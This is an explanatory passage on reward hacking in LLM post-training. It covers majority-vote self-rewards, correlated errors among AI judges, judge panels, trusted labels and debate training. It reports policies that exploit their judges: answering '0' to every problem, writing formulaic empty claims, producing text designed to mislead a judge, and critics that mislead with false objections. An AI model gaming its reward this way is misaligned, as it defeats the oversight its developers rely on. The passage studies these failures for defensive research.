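He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what one round of rewards does to the majority answer. Let $p$ be its share of the policy's answers and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If the policy were trained on that round until it could gain nothing more, the new share would be

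$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the probabilities of all other answers shrink by a common factor. A real update moves in the same direction, but only part of the way.

In the example above, the wrong answer starts at 15.6% and the right one at 12.5%, a lead of two solutions out of 64. With $\beta = 1$, four full rounds raise the wrong answer to 33%, 58%, 79% and then 91%, while the right one falls to 1.3%.

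Zhang and colleagues had already stated the end point as a proposition in 2025: under this reward, the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer converges to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking. The proof relies on three conditions:

- The policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer, so that training on one answer or question doesn't affect the others except through the fact that probabilities sum to 1.
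- The penalty for leaving the starting model is too small to matter.
- The most common answer in each sample is always the policy's most likely answer.

Only the majority answer earns a reward, so its probability $p$ rises at every step. Because $p$ can't exceed 1, it must converge. The written proof then takes the limit to be 1, although a rising sequence can also converge to a lower value. He et al. close this gap by assuming that every update moves $p$ at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way to $p'$. When $p$ is near 1, each update then multiplies $1 - p$ by at most about $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$, which drives it to zero.

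In a test of the prediction, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% in 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed.

With fewer samples, the third condition can fail. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes labels that are wrong because the policy's most likely answer is wrong from those that are wrong because the sample happens to favour a different answer. These correspond respectively to shared and random error in a judge, and more samples remove only the random error. In the example, the right answer would get the most votes in more than a quarter of fresh sets of 64 samples, so chance in the first few steps can determine which answer becomes dominant.

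The first condition fails in any real language model because all questions share the same parameters, so training on one question can improve the answers to others. He et al. used a policy's own confidence as the reward, instead of a vote, and trained it separately on six problems where this mostly rewarded wrong solutions. Two problems it hadn't trained on went from wrong to right. If every question converged on its first majority answer, a policy could not become more accurate than its initial majority vote. Zuo et al. found that policies could exceed that limit, by more than 20 points in one case, probably because of such spillover.

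### Collapse in longer training

Spillover can also ruin a policy. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-answer rewards. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained with the answer key. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

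Gupta and Joshi describe two such collapses. In a run they attribute to He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. In a run by Ye and colleagues (2026), the accuracy of the policy's solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

The convergence proposition alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy to 2.4%. If the policy had settled on its initial majority answer to each question, accuracy would have ended near the share of questions where that answer was right, which is unlikely to be so low for a policy that starts at 44.0%. The policy must also have moved to answers that weren't the most common at first. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a policy answers "0" to every problem. All its solutions agree, so they all earn the full reward whatever the question.

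Good average accuracy can hide milder damage. In a study of three models that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policies lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The formula for $p'$ predicts this pattern. The policy becomes reliably right on questions where its majority answer was already right, which raises the average, but it loses right answers that were in the minority.

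### What delays collapse

He et al. varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples. These choices affected when accuracy fell, but it fell in nearly all settings. The starting model mattered more. Almost all the rewards were wrong by step 40 with Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a Qwen model of the same size already trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were right throughout the run.

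Later methods filter out uncertain questions or use more of the vote than the winning answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using only the majority answer as the label discards the information in the other samples, including correct answers that lost the vote. But according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of these methods still depend on how often the policy generates an answer. They can give less weight to a wrong answer that wins narrowly, but they can't distinguish a wrong answer that wins by a large majority from a correct one.

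Policies trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse in the 600 steps that He and colleagues ran, but those trained on 512 or more did. The researchers suggest that a policy trained on so few problems memorises individual answers without changing how it handles other problems. They also trained a policy on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, all the labels were wrong and the votes were becoming unanimous, yet accuracy on two other tests had improved.

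They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of the method. The policy does keep its general ability, but its samples ended up agreeing on wrong answers to the 32 problems themselves, which are the questions the developer wants answered in test-time training.

### Adding an outside check

Preventing collapse on large datasets seems to require information that doesn't come from the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe three forms of it:

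- **A proof checker.** One method rewards the majority answer only if Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, accepts a proof of it. Averaged over nine tests, the results for three models were about as good as with an answer key (35.40 and 35.56 in one case).
- **Labels for some of the questions.** True answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.
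- **A weak check that weights the vote.** Another method gave more weight to solutions that passed a check with software tools. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were right, but the weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every solution that failed the same check made the results worse.

The example with 10 wrong votes and 8 right ones helps explain the last result. The right answer wins if the check gives correct solutions, on average, more than 1.25 times the weight it gives solutions with the leading wrong answer. Even then, most of the solutions it approves can be wrong, because there are so many more wrong solutions. Using the check as a strict filter also discards correct solutions that it fails to recognise.

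### How much applies to a separate judge

A judge with fixed weights accepts a given answer at the same rate however often the policy writes it, so this feedback loop doesn't arise. If the judge accepts the right answer in the example 70% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time, the right answer gets a higher average reward from the first step, although it is less common. Its low starting share slows its growth but doesn't prevent it from becoming the more common answer. The convergence proposition therefore doesn't apply to a fixed judge.

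A fixed source of reward can still lead to collapse, as with the exploited judges in the previous section. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison that used self-certainty, a score for how confidently a model predicts each next token, as the reward. When a frozen copy of the model computed the score, the policy began to exploit it near step 100. Training did not collapse during the 150-step run when the policy computed the score itself as it changed, though longer runs elsewhere did collapse.

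He and colleagues also tried fixed labels. They took one majority vote on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without voting again. The policy came to match its old majority answers completely, and its accuracy on three other tests fell to zero, even though the labels never changed. The researchers had deliberately overtrained the policy on old samples, so ordinary training against a frozen judge may not end the same way.

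A policy that grades its own solutions is an intermediate case, since it gives verdicts like a judge but changes with every update. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own grading, then recovered and stayed above one half while true accuracy kept rising. The results also depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two grading prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them. Checking a Countdown solution takes a little arithmetic and is much easier than finding one, an advantage that a policy grading its own proofs or essays does not have.

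## Panels of different judges, and a few trusted labels

If repeated calls to one judge make the same mistakes, a developer could use a panel of different models instead. This helps with mistakes that only some of the models make, but language models also share many mistakes, and the panel won't correct those.

### Errors of one model and errors of many

With several judges, the shared error $c$ in the earlier formula splits into two parts, so score $i$ from judge $m$ is

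$$s_{m,i} = t + g + d_m + u_{m,i}$$

Here $g$ is the error common to every judge on the panel and $d_m$ is the error specific to judge $m$. As before, $t$ is true quality and $u$ is random error. If the specific errors are unrelated to each other and $M$ equally good judges give $k$ scores each, the error in the panel's mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{M} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{Mk}$$

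An earlier example had a shared error variance of 0.25 and a random error variance of 1. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.25 is specific to each judge and 0.15 is common to all the judges. The error variance is then 0.281 with 32 scores from one judge and 0.206 with eight scores from each of four judges. Even a very large panel can't reduce it below 0.15.

Some errors are specific to a model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers written by models from the same families. After accounting for answer quality, they found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A mixed panel dilutes this preference. The make-up of the panel changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a balanced panel.

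Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less varied than its list of companies suggests.

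There are several likely reasons for this overlap:

- **Training data.** Models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions.
- **Human preferences.** Many judges learn from similar human ratings. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, all of these judges may learn to reward length.
- **The prompt.** If a rubric doesn't say how strict to be, the judges may all fill the gap in the same way.
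- **Ambiguous items.** When people disagree about an item, the judges may all side with the minority and count as wrong together.

A different kind of judge can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. On Jev's most confident errors, ordinary AI judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be faults in the human labels, since a confident verdict that every judge repeats is sometimes right. Jev and all the AI judges also gave lower average marks than the human raters on six of the seven sets with graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out.

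### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli measured the overlap for a panel of nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For these three sets, the majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer. On RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses.

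| Test | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. On the other tests, the nine votes were worth between 2.0 and 2.5. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes, and the first five judges provide 90% of the value of all nine.

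Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Ambiguity explains only part of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. When Kohli allowed the judges' accuracy to vary with how much people disagreed about an item, at least two thirds of the gap remained on every set. Company ties also explain little. The correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies.

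Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges for written reasoning lowered it to 1.9. But each change applied to all nine judges at once, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

Two effective votes is still more than repeated sampling usually provides. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues described earlier, unlimited votes from one judge were worth at most about 1.5 effective votes. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

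### When a panel is the better choice

A developer without labelled items can't tell which judge is best, so the relevant comparison is between the panel and a typical member. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 points on average.

Most of the case for panels rests on comparisons of this kind. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that a varied panel of smaller models did better than a single frontier judge at up to a seventh of the cost. Kohli argues that this is compatible with the nine-judge result, because averaging out individual judges' quirks makes it easier for a panel to beat its average member than its best one. Small panels seem to be enough. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a panel of two different models had less bias than the average single judge, and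 that using more than three added little.

When labels are available to identify the best judge, using it alone is often better than taking a panel's vote, because weaker members can outvote it. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answering legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

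### Modelling the dependence between judges

A plain vote counts judges with overlapping errors as if each added new evidence. Suppose judges A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, and half of all answers are right. A and B pass an answer and C fails it. If their errors are independent, each vote changes the odds by a factor of four, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is right. But if B always copies A, the two passes count as one, and the odds are even.

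Standard methods for weighting votes mostly ignore this overlap. Kohli tried Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any test, and that 11% was a gain of only 0.8 points. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

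Newer methods model the dependence in more detail. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics in which neighbouring magnets influence each other. Let $b_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ passes an item and 0 if it fails it, and let $y$ be the true label. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

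$$\exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} b_j + \sum_{j<l} W_{jl}^{(y)} b_j b_l\right)$$

The number $h_j^{(y)}$ sets how readily judge $j$ passes items with label $y$. A positive $W_{jl}^{(y)}$ makes judges $j$ and $l$ more likely to pass the same items. Dividing the probability for $y = 1$ by the one for $y = 0$ and taking the logarithm gives the evidence in favour of a pass:

$$\text{constant} + \sum_j a_j b_j + \sum_{j<l} w_{jl} b_j b_l$$

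where $a_j = h_j^{(1)} - h_j^{(0)}$ and $w_{jl} = W_{jl}^{(1)} - W_{jl}^{(0)}$. If the judges influence each other equally for both labels, every $w_{jl}$ is zero and the rule is a weighted vote. If they don't, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence. For example, two judges that often pass wrong answers together, but rarely agree on right ones, would get a negative $w_{jl}$.

The parameters come from unlabelled votes. The fitting procedure guesses the labels, estimates the parameters from those guesses, then uses them to improve the guesses, and repeats. With six judges, the results were:

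| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Same dependence for both labels | Dependence varies with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are far larger than Kohli's, but the two studies tested different methods on different data. The table also compares the new method only with voting. Kohli's best single judge often beat the vote by several points, so choosing one good judge might have achieved part of the improvement.

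All such methods need an assumption in place of labels, because scores alone can't separate quality from shared error. The fitting procedure sorts the items into two groups by their vote patterns, and the developer must assume these groups are the right and wrong answers rather than, say, the long and short ones. *CARE* (2026) treats quality and shared influences, such as a preference for long answers, as separate hidden factors, and proves that the quality factor can be recovered without labels under certain conditions. One version assumes that the dominant pattern in the judges' scores is quality, which presumably fails if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality.

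### Training against a panel

Training with a panel of judges reduces the reward for some loopholes. Suppose each of five judges either always passes or always fails responses that use a given loophole. If the loophole fools two judges, it gets a reward of 0.4 with averaging and 0 with a majority vote. If it fools three, it gets 0.6 with averaging and the full reward of 1 with a majority vote. If it fools all five, it gets the full reward under either rule, and also if the developer uses the lowest score. The policy has fewer useful loopholes to find, but training favours the ones that fool the most judges.

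Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both effects with scalar reward models. They pretrained five copies of a small language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each on the same human ratings. Selecting summaries by the average of the five scores gave a 90% win rate over the original policy's summaries, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. Five models that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%. In reinforcement learning, the separately pretrained models also led to reward hacking less often than the models with shared pretraining.

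But some patterns appeared whether the policy trained on one reward model or all five. A chat policy began writing about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the rating data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models gave higher scores for these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs had moved far from the rated examples, where all five models extrapolated in the same wrong way. Their scores differed little there, so a penalty for disagreement wouldn't have helped.

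Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this result. They consider the best possible policy when training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. That policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Now let $r$ be the mean of $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same source. As $n$ grows, the true quality of the trained policy approaches that of a policy trained on the source's average reward, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A large enough group removes the problem if the average reward equals the true one, but any bias in the average reward remains however large $n$ is.

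Under the same formula, a small common error can have a large effect. If two answers are equally good but every reward model overrates one of them by 0.3, training with $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the overrated answer relative to the other by $e^{3}$, or about 20. Adding more reward models with the same error doesn't change this factor.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of language models as the source of reward. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved GSM8K problems, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained with the answer key. In much longer runs, accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions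 had become formulaic, with empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

They then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted. The variance formula above would predict this, since averaging removed noise and some judge-specific error but left the common error. However, the panel was small, and one of the judges, the policy itself, changed during training.

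### A stronger judge as the check

A developer might keep a stronger judge out of training and use it only to check the results. This works as long as the loopholes that fool the training judge don't also fool the stronger one.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how it can fail. They used gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some small judges gave a score directly, and others learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning to reason before scoring. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges.

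The check with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge, worked when the training judge didn't reason. The policies' scores from the training judge became almost perfect, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened with training judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it took longer with larger ones. When the training judge did reason, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. But the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently wrote text designed to mislead a judge instead of doing the task. After they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target this behaviour, it still gave the answers high scores.

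The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On creative writing it beat the reference model about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of several much larger models. A developer who relied on either check would have concluded that the training had worked.

Imitation probably explains part of this. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the stronger judge's written reasoning, policies trained with those judges scored well with the training judge but not with gpt-oss-120b. Learning from the reasoning may have passed on the stronger judge's weaknesses along with its skills. Imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judges, also overrated the answers.

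Eisenstein and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem. A large reward model trained on the same ratings as the panel detected less reward hacking than a language model not trained on them.

### What a trusted label adds

A trusted label doesn't come from a judge, so it can distinguish a good answer from a poor one that every judge overrates, which votes alone can't do.

In training, a few labels had a large effect. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run with the policy as its own judge, but showed the judge the true answer to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the problems had true answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The policy didn't see these answers while writing its solutions, so it couldn't tell which problems had them and use empty phrases only on the others.

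Surprisingly, labelling 1% of the problems was enough, even though the loophole still raised the reward on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the labels anchor the judge's notion of correctness, which is plausible because the judge and the policy were the same model. The logarithm in the reward may also have helped. In a made-up example, suppose a loophole raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on unlabelled problems, but a wrong answer on a labelled problem gets a probability of only 0.001. The table shows the average gain and loss per problem.

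| Reward | Gain on the 99% without labels | Loss on the 1% with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0.041 | 0.069 |

The rare loss outweighs the frequent gain with the logarithm, but not with the plain probability. Their algorithm also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have shrunk the large differences on labelled problems. With pass/fail verdicts or standard GRPO, a developer might therefore need labels on far more than 1% of the problems. In the majority-answer training from the previous section, labels on 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the developers chose those problems carefully.

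Labels can also help detect loopholes. If a share $f$ of the policy's answers uses a loophole, the chance that a random sample of $n$ answers contains at least one such answer is $1 - (1-f)^n$. A careful check of 14 answers has a 96% chance of including a loophole that appears in 20% of answers. If the loophole appears in only 1% of answers, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of including it. That is still far fewer than the 100,000 pairs that Afrin and Shihab would need for a useful guarantee, because finding one bad answer is easier than proving that bad answers are rare.

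Measuring a judge's overall accuracy takes more labels. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and graded model against true answers, because judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, combining its verdicts with labels can at best halve the number of labels needed.

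A developer can use the same answer key to grade every solution the policy ever writes to a mathematics problem. But a human mark on an essay applies only to that essay, so the developer has to collect new marks as the policy changes.

For many tasks, such labels are scarce or don't exist. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summarising long documents or coding sessions, open-ended research, and decisions that involve subjective values. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to check quickly. Some tasks have labels for only part of what matters. Tests can show that code runs, for example, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain.

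### Giving the judge a critic

If trusted labels aren't available, a developer can still give the judge more information. In debate training, one model writes a solution, another writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both before giving its verdict. If the critique points to a real mistake that the judge would have missed on every call, it can raise the judge's chance of a correct verdict on that item above one half, which extra votes alone can't do.

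Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$, so the critic earned more by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

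The comparison run without a critic also averaged eight verdicts, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight verdicts therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking, although this run didn't vary the number of verdicts.

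| Training | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Holds |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is a modest 2.1 points, but peak accuracy understates the benefit. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably train past that point and end up with a worse policy than the one in the table.

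The critic had to learn alongside the solver. In early tests, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. This may be because the solver keeps finding new ways to mislead the judge, and a critic that learns can respond to them. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critique alone then gave less protection, but letting the solver reply to it made up for much of the loss.

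A critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew long and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

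The judge limits what a critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained critics using true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. A critic may therefore be able to recognize a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge.

Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that it depends on both sides trying to win, since a solver and critic that cooperated could mislead the judge. The evidence so far comes from problems with a definite final answer. On essays or questions of judgement, a persuasive but unfair critique may be much harder for the judge to recognise.
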